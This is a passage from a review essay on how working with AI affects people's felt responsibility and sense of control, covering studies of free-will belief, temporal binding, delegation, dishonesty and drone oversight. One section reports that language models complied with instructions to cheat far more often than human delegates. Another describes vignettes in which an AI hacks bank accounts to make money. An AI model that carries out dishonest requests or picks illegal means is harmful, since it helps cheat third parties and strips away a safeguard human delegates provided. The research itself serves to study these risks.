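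People who saw a prediction directly from the AI gave 31.46% of their points on average, compared with 35.83% for those who saw none. But seeing a prediction did not significantly push people outside the predicted range. The exception was people with high reactance, a tendency to resist perceived limits on their freedom. Seeing a prediction led them to give less relative to the predicted range.

Gorny and colleagues considered whether people gave less because the prediction changed their idea of a normal gift, rather than to defy the AI. Someone who had planned to give 100 points, for example, might learn that the model predicted between 51 and 100 and decide that 60 was normal. The groups did not differ significantly in what they thought other people gave or considered appropriate, which counts against this explanation. The study used belief in free will only as a control variable, so it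 did not test whether the predictions lowered that belief. If some participants did defy the AI to prove that they were free, their belief in free will was still strong enough to affect their giving.

### One session and years of work

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, while a reviewer may work with an agent for years. The real interviews in Study 2 by Gabbiadini and colleagues were among the longest contacts with AI, at about 40 minutes. The researchers warn that the effects they found may be short-lived and call for studies that follow people over time.

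Repeated exposure could strengthen or weaken any effect. Daily use would also show the reviewer the agent's failures. After watching it confuse two claimants with the same surname, or accept an invoice that any colleague would have rejected, she might think more highly of human judgement than before. A participant who reads one article about remarkable progress in AI doesn't see these failures.

Experiments usually measure people's opinions minutes after exposure, when any effect should be near its peak. Reading a text that argues against free will has had no detectable lasting effect on belief, and the same might be true of reading about AI or chatting briefly with a bot.

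However, experiments could miss a lasting change that has already happened. Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people who now use these models routinely would still respond the same way. In a recent experiment, participants in both the treatment and control groups may have used AI for years. If that had slowly lowered their belief in free will, the experiment would not show it, because comparing the groups reveals only the effect of one more article or conversation. In the study with the two boxes, participants believed that an AI they knew nothing about was more accurate than chance, which suggests that people come to experiments with existing beliefs about AI.

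Repeating a task within a session can show how people change over a few rounds, but it is weak evidence of how they change over years. In Study 4, Naito and Shirado had 201 people choose between the boxes five times and told them after each round what the AI had predicted. When it always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that a few rounds of feedback can change what people do without changing how accurate they think the AI is.

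To test the chain properly, researchers could work with an insurer that introduces agents one office at a time. Before the agents arrive and at intervals afterwards, they would ask reviewers about their belief in free will, their control over decisions and how responsible they feel. They would compare the answers with those from offices still waiting for agents. New software often brings heavier workloads and fears about jobs, so the researchers would also need a group that saw the agents at work but kept handling claims by hand. If belief in free will fell in that group too, loss of control could not easily explain it.

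### How small the effect of the chain could be

Even if exposure to AI lowered belief in free will, the resulting change in felt responsibility could be hard to detect. Suppose exposure lowered belief by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in laboratory studies and of the difference in Study 1 with the imagined recruiters. Suppose also that each standard deviation of belief changed felt responsibility by 0.1 standard deviations. The second number is only a guess, but a modest one seems reasonable because Crone and Levy found no significant link between belief in free will and either generosity or cheating. The total effect on felt responsibility would be 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations.

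For an experiment that compares two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A *d* of 0.03 requires about 17,400 people per group. The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions. The larger drop in belief, 0.57, comes from the real chat with a recruiting bot.

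| Drop in belief in free will | Effect of each unit of belief on felt responsibility | Total effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 4,800 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 1,900 |
| 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.171 | 540 |

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be too small to notice in an office. If felt responsibility had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the average would fall by less than 0.04 points. Any effect on the quality of oversight would probably be even smaller.

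But an average can hide larger changes in a few people. If one reviewer in ten lost 0.3 standard deviations of felt responsibility and the others lost nothing, the average drop would also be 0.03. The recruiter studies give some reason to consider this possibility. In the pilot and Study 2, answers about free will varied about twice as much in the AI group as in the human group, which could mean that some people's belief fell sharply while others' hardly changed.

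The calculation covers only effects that pass through belief in free will. An experiment with 200 people per group can reliably detect an effect of about 0.28, far larger than the chain would produce under any of these assumptions. If a study of that size finds that people feel clearly less responsible when they work with AI, the more likely explanation is that the AI has changed how much control they have over the work.

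## Sense of control and moral distance when AI does the work, 2012 to 2026

On the direct route, a reviewer who has less say in a decision may feel less responsible for it, whatever she believes about minds. Psychologists began studying how automation changes people's sense of control years before AI agents could handle an insurance claim. Many of the experiments rely on temporal binding, an indirect measure based on how long the gap between an action and its effect seems.

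### One trial in a flight simulator

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe two main ways to measure binding. In one, people watch a clock on a screen and report the time at which they acted or the effect occurred. This method shows whether the action seems to come later or the effect earlier, but it is slow and hard to combine with a visual task. In the other, people estimate the time between the action and the effect.

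Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the second method with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them an expert in flying. Each participant watched a simulated aircraft follow a set path. In a typical trial, another aircraft appeared on the path, circled in red. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the press. After 1.5 seconds, a message appeared saying that the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated the delay between the press and the message.

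If she said 1.2 seconds, but 1.6 on a similar trial in which the computer chose the heading, the researchers would read the shorter estimate as stronger binding, and so as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. They could learn little from a single estimate, since some people guess too long or too short whatever they are doing.

The experiment had four levels of automation. At the lowest, the computer pointed out the conflict and the participant did everything else. At the second, the computer also chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and the participant only had to press the button. At the highest, the computer did everything while the participant watched and estimated the time between the green light and the message.

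With each increase in automation, people judged the gap to be longer and gave lower ratings, from 0 to 3, of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person (−.84 on average), but each correlation is calculated from only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly. At the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, automation had no significant effect on estimates of the gap.

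The third level most resembles a claims reviewer's job, because participants only approved what the computer had prepared. They pressed the same button at all three levels, but the press seemed further from its effect when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. According to Didion and colleagues, a later experiment by Coyle and others found that a little help from a computer left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot of help weakened it, even when that help got them to their goal.

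Berberian and colleagues asked participants about causing the manoeuvre, not about being responsible for it. Still, their two measures agreed, so binding looked like a convenient way to study the sense of control without relying on self-reports.

### A partner that could step in

The two measures gave different results when Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, paired people with a partner who might act first. Earlier studies had found that people report less control over an outcome when another person or a robot could also have acted, but not when a mechanical pump could have.

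In the new experiments, a white circle grew on the participant's screen, and she could stop it by pressing the space bar. She lost points on every trial, fewer if she waited longer, but the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. She worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the researchers introduced as an artificial partner who could also stop the circle. They had programmed Bobby to act on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size.

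The participant's key press produced a tone, and the circle turned green 0.6 to 1 second later. She then held down the space bar for as long as she thought that gap had lasted, and rated her control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers divided the gap she reproduced by the real one, so a lower ratio means stronger binding. When people watched the circle stop by itself, the average ratio was 1.10 and the average control rating was 32.07.

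A second experiment used slightly longer gaps and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| Condition | Gap, experiment 1 (123 people) | Control, experiment 1 | Gap, experiment 2 (102 people) | Control, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.98 | 68.66 | 0.89 | 71.56 |
| Bobby watching | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 69.74 |
| Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 63.45 | 0.84 | 61.98 |

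When a partner could also act, people reported less control but showed stronger binding. These averages cover only trials on which the participant pressed the key, so people felt less in control of outcomes they had produced themselves, apparently because Bobby could have produced them instead.

The evidence is stronger for the drop in reported control than for the change in binding. The drop had a *d* of 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, and the combined data were more than a thousand times as likely if the drop was real as if it was not. The change in binding was smaller (0.24 and 0.28), and the combined data were only three times as likely if it was real. Binding did not differ significantly between the condition in which Bobby could act and the one in which Bobby only watched, although Le and colleagues argue that it grew because Bobby could act.

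They suggest that the split arose because a partner changes two things. Someone working alone has to press the key to avoid the worst result. With Bobby there, she can wait, so pressing becomes more of a choice, and other studies have found stronger binding when people have more choice. But she also has to guess what Bobby will do, which makes the decision harder, and she may experience that difficulty as a loss of control.

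The second experiment helps to separate the direct route from the feared chain, because Bobby was on the screen in two conditions but could act in only one. Reported control fell when Bobby could act, but not detectably when Bobby only watched. In the first experiment, people's tendency to see human qualities in machines was almost unrelated to their control ratings (a correlation of −.04). Both results fit the direct route, but they are weaker evidence against the chain, because watching an emoji sometimes stop a circle is unlikely to change how people think about their own minds.

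### When binding and ratings disagree

Le and colleagues interpret the control ratings as a sign of how people consciously attribute responsibility, but they did not ask participants how responsible they felt. A participant could report less control because she shared the task and still think she was responsible for the lost points. The data therefore don't establish that an artificial partner makes people feel more responsible, as the binding results alone might suggest, or less responsible, as the control ratings alone might suggest.

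In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) did ask participants about responsibility, and the study's measures diverged in the opposite direction. The 36 participants, all women, worked in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and "victim". In one condition, the commander told the agent whether to give the victim a painful electric shock, and the commander and agent each earned €0.05 per shock. In another, the agent decided alone while the commander watched.

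The women rated their own responsibility at 81.5% on average when they gave the orders, which was not significantly below the 89% they reported when they decided and pressed the key themselves. When they followed orders, the figure was 41%. However, their time estimates when they gave orders were almost the same as when they only watched. They judged the gap between the key press and a tone at 477 milliseconds when they gave orders, 475 when they only watched, and 437 when they acted freely.

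Part of this difference may arise because commanders spoke their orders and then judged the time gap after someone else's key press. Binding may depend on moving one's own hand. Caspar and colleagues also suspect that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly. The same problem affects any survey of professional overseers, whose employers have usually told them they are responsible.

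Didion and colleagues found a similar split when people gave instructions to a computer. Participants showed binding for the computer's first response to an instruction but not for the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. A claims reviewer who tells an agent to pay a particular invoice might therefore not immediately feel that she had made the payment, but would say that she had if asked. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility can't rely on this feeling and should prompt people to reflect on what they have done.

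Other research gives further reasons not to use binding as a measure of felt responsibility:

- In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, felt responsibility differed between people who gave orders and people who only passed them on, but their time estimates did not.
- In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024), people's binding scores did not correlate with their answers to a questionnaire about their sense of agency.
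- *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people moved together, but not when a person moved with a computer.

The last result poses the most difficulty for research on AI, because it suggests that binding may work least well when a machine is involved.

Even a good measure of the sense of agency might not predict what people do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* summarises a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle. Their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

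### Writing with an assistant

Generative AI, like the autopilot, changes how much of the work a person does. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) measured both this change and perceived responsibility in an experiment where 138 people completed a writing task, either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. They studied psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine".

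Participants who used the assistant felt less ownership of the text. Rose and colleagues trace this to four changes: participants felt less control over the writing, put less of themselves into it, knew the text less well, and found that it matched their idea of themselves less closely. They also reported feeling less responsible, and in a mediation analysis the loss of ownership accounted for all of that drop.

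This is better evidence for the direct route than the binding experiments, because the researchers asked about responsibility itself. Their explanation also involves no change in how people think about minds. When an agent drafts a rejection letter, the reviewer has not chosen the words or learned the details of the file by writing them down, so she may feel the letter is less hers.

The mediation analysis is less certain than the drop in responsibility because, as in the cheating experiments, it doesn't show which change came first. Feeling less responsible for the text may have made people feel that it was less theirs. With about 69 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so it could easily have missed other ways the assistant reduced responsibility.

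The participants who wrote by hand had also produced the text themselves, which a reviewer hasn't done even when the draft comes from a colleague. To find out what difference AI makes to a reviewer, researchers would have to compare reviewing an agent's draft with reviewing a person's.

### Telling a machine to cheat

People may also use a machine to distance themselves from wrongdoing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue that cheating causes moral discomfort because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. People may avoid some of that discomfort if they can get a machine to cheat without spelling out how.

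They tested this by showing people ten rolls of a die and paying them one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a machine do it. The second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional, and about half of those who could delegate did. The results were almost the same in both studies.

| How people reported | What counted as honest | Share honest | 95% confidence interval, study 1 | 95% confidence interval, study 2 |
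|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing a rule for each number | Every rule gave the true number | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing data to train the machine | Choosing the data with accurate reports | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

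The vaguer the instruction, the fewer people were honest. Someone can cheat by turning the dial towards "maximize profit" without mentioning a false number, whereas cheating by writing a rule means telling the machine to report, say, a 6 when the die shows a 2.

The last figure partly reflects how the researchers scored the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But people did not choose at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this condition cheated as much as they could, compared with about one in six if they had chosen at random. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the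 reported rolls instead of sorting people into groups.

How vague the instructions are seems to matter more than whether they go to a human or an AI agent. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both kinds of agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask the AI agent to cheat significantly more than the human. In a fourth study, on tax reporting, people wanted the AI agent to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

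When told to cheat as much as possible, human delegates obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The language models obeyed about 60% to 95% of the time. These were models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But an insurer that replaces clerks with AI agents could lose an unplanned safeguard if some of the clerks would have refused to reject valid claims.

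Köbis and colleagues asked about felt responsibility only as one of several exploratory questions at the end. In the first study, for example, participants rated how guilty they felt about their bonus and how responsible they felt for their choices. The researchers say that their measures of moral emotions across all four studies had no clear interpretation. Their evidence that delegation can increase cheating is strong, but the idea that people cheat more because they feel less responsible is still inferred from how participants behaved. People who used the dial may have felt fully responsible for the setting but not thought of it as lying.

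### Leaving a moral choice to AI

People may want to avoid a hard decision even when they can't make money by cheating. In *Trusting machines with morality*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Hüholt and Szech (2026) had people choose between two donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could instead send $7 to a charity that would give vitamin A to seven children. They could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn the outcome. The delegate was an AI for half of the participants and another participant for the rest.

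In the first study, with 800 people, 17% delegated the choice when offered an AI, compared with 6.75% when offered a person. In the second, with more than 4,800 Germans and Americans, 27.8% delegated when offered an AI and 18.3% when offered a person. This is surprising because people usually tell researchers they don't want machines to make moral decisions.

Hüholt and Szech think that AI makes it easier to shift responsibility. To test this, they told half of the people in the second study that the choice was hypothetical, since responsibility should weigh more heavily when the consequences are real. People were more likely to delegate to AI when the consequences were real (29.7%) than when they were hypothetical (25.9%), but less likely to delegate to a human (15.9% against 20.7%).

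Hüholt and Szech measured felt responsibility by asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how far they had a moral duty to make the decision. Those who delegated scored 0.76 points lower than those who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. But people chose whether to delegate, and Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do so.

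A rough calculation from their figures supports that explanation. The researchers randomly assigned people to a group that could delegate to an AI or one that could delegate to a human, so comparing the averages for everyone in each group is fairer. The baseline is the average score of people who could have delegated to a human but decided for themselves. The 18.3% who did delegate to a human scored 0.76 points lower, so the average for everyone offered a human delegate was 0.183 × 0.76, or about 0.14 points, below that baseline.

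People who turned down an AI delegate scored 0.16 points above the baseline for felt responsibility. The 27.8% who accepted one scored a full point lower than those who turned it down. The average for everyone offered an AI was about 0.12 points below the same baseline (0.16 − 0.278 × 1.00 = −0.118). Being offered an AI delegate instead of a human one barely changed how responsible people felt on average. More people accepted an AI delegate than a human one, but those who accepted may largely have been people who already felt less responsible. Because everyone could delegate to someone, the study can't show whether having that option lowers felt responsibility.

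The reasons people gave in the first study are also inconclusive. Of those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to an AI. The most common reason for choosing the AI, also given by 44%, was that it would make a better decision.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of this confidence is an excuse. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, a small difference (*d* = 0.17). Among people with a human delegate, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. A similar excuse could affect oversight. A reviewer with forty files left on a Friday has a motive to believe that the agent is usually right, because that belief would make it easier to approve the files unread without feeling negligent.

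### ChatGPT as a go-between

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) tested whether AI could create moral distance even when it did very little. Participants in a dictator game divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a code needed for payment. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

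Those who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less money. Naturally generous people were more likely to involve it, so a difference in character is unlikely to explain why this group gave less. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program did the same job under the same rules. This let them separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from other effects, such as the social distance that any go-between creates. They conclude that people used the AI to offload some of their own responsibility.

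The study asked participants how much responsibility they attributed to the AI, and those who attributed more were more likely to involve it. This does not quite show that they felt less responsible themselves, because someone can think that the AI shares responsibility for a mean offer and still feel entirely responsible for making it. The evidence for how responsible participants felt is again their conduct.

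The effect on conduct may not be general. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are studying delegation in the dictator game and three cooperation games, in a project designed for 3,200 people. According to first results published by RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, people who delegated to AI made more generous choices in the dictator game than people who played for themselves, the opposite of what Tontrup and Sprigman found. In the other three games, delegation made people less cooperative. The dictator game results may differ because people in the newer study gave the AI rules, goals, training data or written instructions, while ChatGPT in Tontrup and Sprigman's study only delivered a decision the person had already made. In all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, so some of what looks like an escape from responsibility may be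 a preference for whatever earns more.

None of these delegation studies asked people to check a machine's decision before it took effect. A claims reviewer usually hasn't chosen to delegate anything, and she sees the agent's proposal before she signs it. How responsible she feels may depend a good deal on what she can do at that point. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, people felt less responsible when they had only one available action.

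## How responsible people feel when they oversee AI or work beside it

A reviewer who feels less responsible once an agent prepares her files may be right, because she may now have less influence over the result. To tell whether the feeling is accurate, researchers need a separate measure of what she contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They separate role responsibility, meaning the duties an organisation assigns to an operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to outcomes. They argue that causal responsibility is often small even when the operator has major duties.

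### Measuring what an operator contributes

The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. When the system and the operator each choose between two answers, such as "pay" and "reject", the operator's share is

*R* = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the operator's decision before anyone knows the system's recommendation, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. *R* is 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict her decision at all, and 0 if it is enough to predict her decision with certainty.

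Suppose the agent recommends paying half of the claims, and the reviewer follows it 90% of the time, whether it recommends paying or not. Then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so her share is 47%. If she follows it 99% of the time, her share drops to 8%.

The share measures only what the reviewer adds beyond the agent's recommendation, so a high share doesn't mean good work. A reviewer who ignored the agent and decided by coin toss would score 100%. A reviewer who studied every file and reached the same conclusion as the agent 99% of the time would score 8%, the same as one who copied the agent's answers and changed a few at random.

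Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people's own ratings match this share. In the first experiment, 60 students played a factory inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but some were the same height as good ones. A system classified each item and showed the result as a red or green square. Every student judged 100 items with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. For half of the students, the rectangles were hard to tell apart, and without help they could do only about as well as the worse system. The rectangles were easier to tell apart for the other half, who could do about as well as the better system.

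In the second experiment, 30 students judged the hard rectangles. They used the accurate system and an over-cautious version of it, which caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items. The predicted share in the table is for students who make the best possible use of both the rectangle and the system.

| Students' ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating of contribution (1–7) |
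|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (experiment 2) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (experiment 2) | Over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The average ratings closely followed the measured shares (a correlation of .943), but that figure comes from only six pairs of averages and doesn't show how accurate each student was. The ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what students had contributed. A reviewer who thinks highly of an agent might therefore feel that she adds little, even if she often overrules it.

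The students were rating reliance, for example whether they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities. Only one question, whether a human remains responsible for the process when this system helps, used the word "responsible". In the first experiment, low-ability students who had just used the accurate system averaged 4.3 on this question but rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the answers suggest that people can think they added little and still think a human has to answer for the outcome.

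### When only one action is left

In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues asked overseers directly about their own responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a problem, such as bad weather, and control passed to the participant. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

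An AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked sensible. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

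People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. The effect was large, with the number of actions accounting for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers (estimated from *H* = 98.87). The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another, but with about 69 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of less than half a standard deviation between, say, two actions and six.

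This is good evidence for the direct route, because everyone oversaw the same drone with the same AI system, and the main difference was how much choice the system left them. A weaker belief in free will would not obviously explain why responsibility dropped only when people had no alternative left. The study did not measure that belief, though, so it can't rule out a small effect of this kind as well.

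The last video also shows that felt responsibility can be inaccurate. Nobody could have prevented that crash, so the people with one action, who felt least responsible, were closest to the truth. The others didn't know that every option would fail, and apparently felt more responsible because they seemed to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which give people options but no real influence.

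### Feeling responsible and overseeing well

The group with one action felt the least responsible but made the most accurate decisions in the first nine videos, because the only action available was always the right one. The other three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

The AI produced the good results and made no mistakes in those nine videos for a person to catch, so the experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible makes people better overseers. Participants given one action rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. They might well have accepted a wrong action too, but the experiment didn't test this.

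People can also feel very responsible while making poor decisions. In Douer and Meyer's factory task, low-ability students overruled the accurate system too often because they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better to follow its red and green signals than to judge the rectangles themselves.

People may feel that a decision is fully theirs even when AI has shaped it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied this with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from actors on a video call, from an "AI" that gave only its choice, or from an "AI" that added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The AI's answers were recordings played by an assistant. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what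 most people would consider right.

The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and more than the AI that gave none. The size of this influence is uncertain because they describe the measure inconsistently. They define it as the distance between people's answers and a control-group baseline, yet they treat a small distance as a sign of conformity.

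Venerina and colleagues also interviewed some of the participants. One who had heard the AI's reasons admitted that there was "something of a hint" in them, but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine." The researchers present the interviews as illustrations, which can't show how common this feeling was. But people in this group apparently meant what they said, since only 2.6% of their spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with 56% among those who had heard the actors.

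The factory students judged their own contribution fairly well, perhaps because they could see for every item whether they had followed the signal. Someone who accepts an argument has no such record. If an agent explains why an invoice looks padded, the reviewer may adopt its reasoning and later remember the conclusion as her own. She would still feel responsible, but that feeling would be little evidence of whether she could have spotted a flaw in the argument.

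### Sharing a mistake with a machine

Working with AI can also make people assign more responsibility to themselves. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found this in four studies with 1,801 people, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else.

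| Study | People | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | One's own | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another person's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another person's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | One's own | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4, own role | 601 in both versions | One's own | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |
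| 4, other's role | | Another person's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |

(The paper also gives the first average in Study 2 as 65.59, but 64.59 fits its other statistics.)

Nyilasy and colleagues expected this result because people think AI has little autonomy. An AI works within limits that other people set, so the human teammate seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In Study 2, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points of difference, a little under half. Participants also thought that the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain the effect, and neither did a feeling that AI threatened their worth at work.

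These findings are hard to reconcile with the fear that exposure to AI agents leads people to see humans as machines too, and so to feel less responsible. Participants seem to have contrasted the human with the AI and treated the human as the one who was free to decide. However, the researchers measured autonomy only in Study 2, where participants judged another employee. People plausibly apply the same logic to themselves, but the studies didn't test this.

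The evidence has other limits. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the result of Study 1 only just reached significance (*p* = .036). The situations were imaginary, so no participant risked a job or harmed a real applicant. The slider also made people divide responsibility between two teammates. Someone who thinks it is odd to hold software responsible has to move the marker towards the human, even if she doesn't feel very responsible herself. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people rated their own responsibility separately from the AI's.

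Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found no such effect in an experiment where people made actual decisions. In their version of the dictator game, two partners decided together, and people felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine partner as with a human one. But studies of other imagined situations gave results similar to those of Nyilasy's team. *Not in Control, but Liable* reports that, in seven experiments with 2,668 people, participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for an accident than passengers in an ordinary taxi, although neither group was driving. The same was true when participants imagined being the occupant.

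### How the results fit together

The drone experiment and the loan studies can both hold despite their apparent conflict, because they made different comparisons. Faas's team varied how many actions the overseer could take. Nyilasy's team varied whether the teammate was an AI or a person, and left the human's powers vague. The same reviewer may take more responsibility for a mistake she shares with an agent than for one she shares with a colleague, and still feel much less responsible if the software only lets her approve. The earlier finding that people report less control when a virtual partner can act for them is also compatible with this, since feeling less in control need not mean feeling less responsible.

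If people take on more responsibility because AI seems to lack autonomy, the effect might shrink as agents come to seem more autonomous. This is an inference that none of these studies tested on people's own sense of responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might even reverse when an AI has broad authority or when procedures constrain the human. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes how this could happen, with people who treat an AI as an agent excusing a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided".

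Studies of how observers judge other people give the inference some support. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 adults about a legal decision that had gone wrong. In the first version, AI only searched for documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that a human reviewer could inspect and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. The responsibility participants assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The reviewer's authority shrank as the AI's role grew, so the results don't show which change mattered. An older study, *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found that people held a supervisor less responsible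 for a completely autonomous system than for a supervised one.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) separates the choice of a goal from the choice of means. In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 versus 42.2) and blamed it more (78.4 versus 45). The second study, with about 160 people, varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the means.

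| Who chose the goal | Who chose to hack | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User | AI | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI | AI | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Judgements changed sharply when the AI chose the illegal means, but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. If felt responsibility works the same way, the reviewer's might stay steady until an agent starts making the choices she thinks of as hers, and then drop, rather than fade gradually as agents improve. The drone experiment also found a drop at one point and no clear decline before it.

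Carro and Lagnado's participants may have blamed the AI mainly because it was the one that chose to break the law, so its autonomy may not fully explain their blame. In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame* found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, regardless of whether the offender was a human or a machine.

Even so, people treated AI and human agents differently. In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants rated the AI at about 27 as a cause, compared with 50.9 for a human who gave the same harmless instruction. This resembles the loan studies, in which people assigned a larger share to the human when the other party was a machine.

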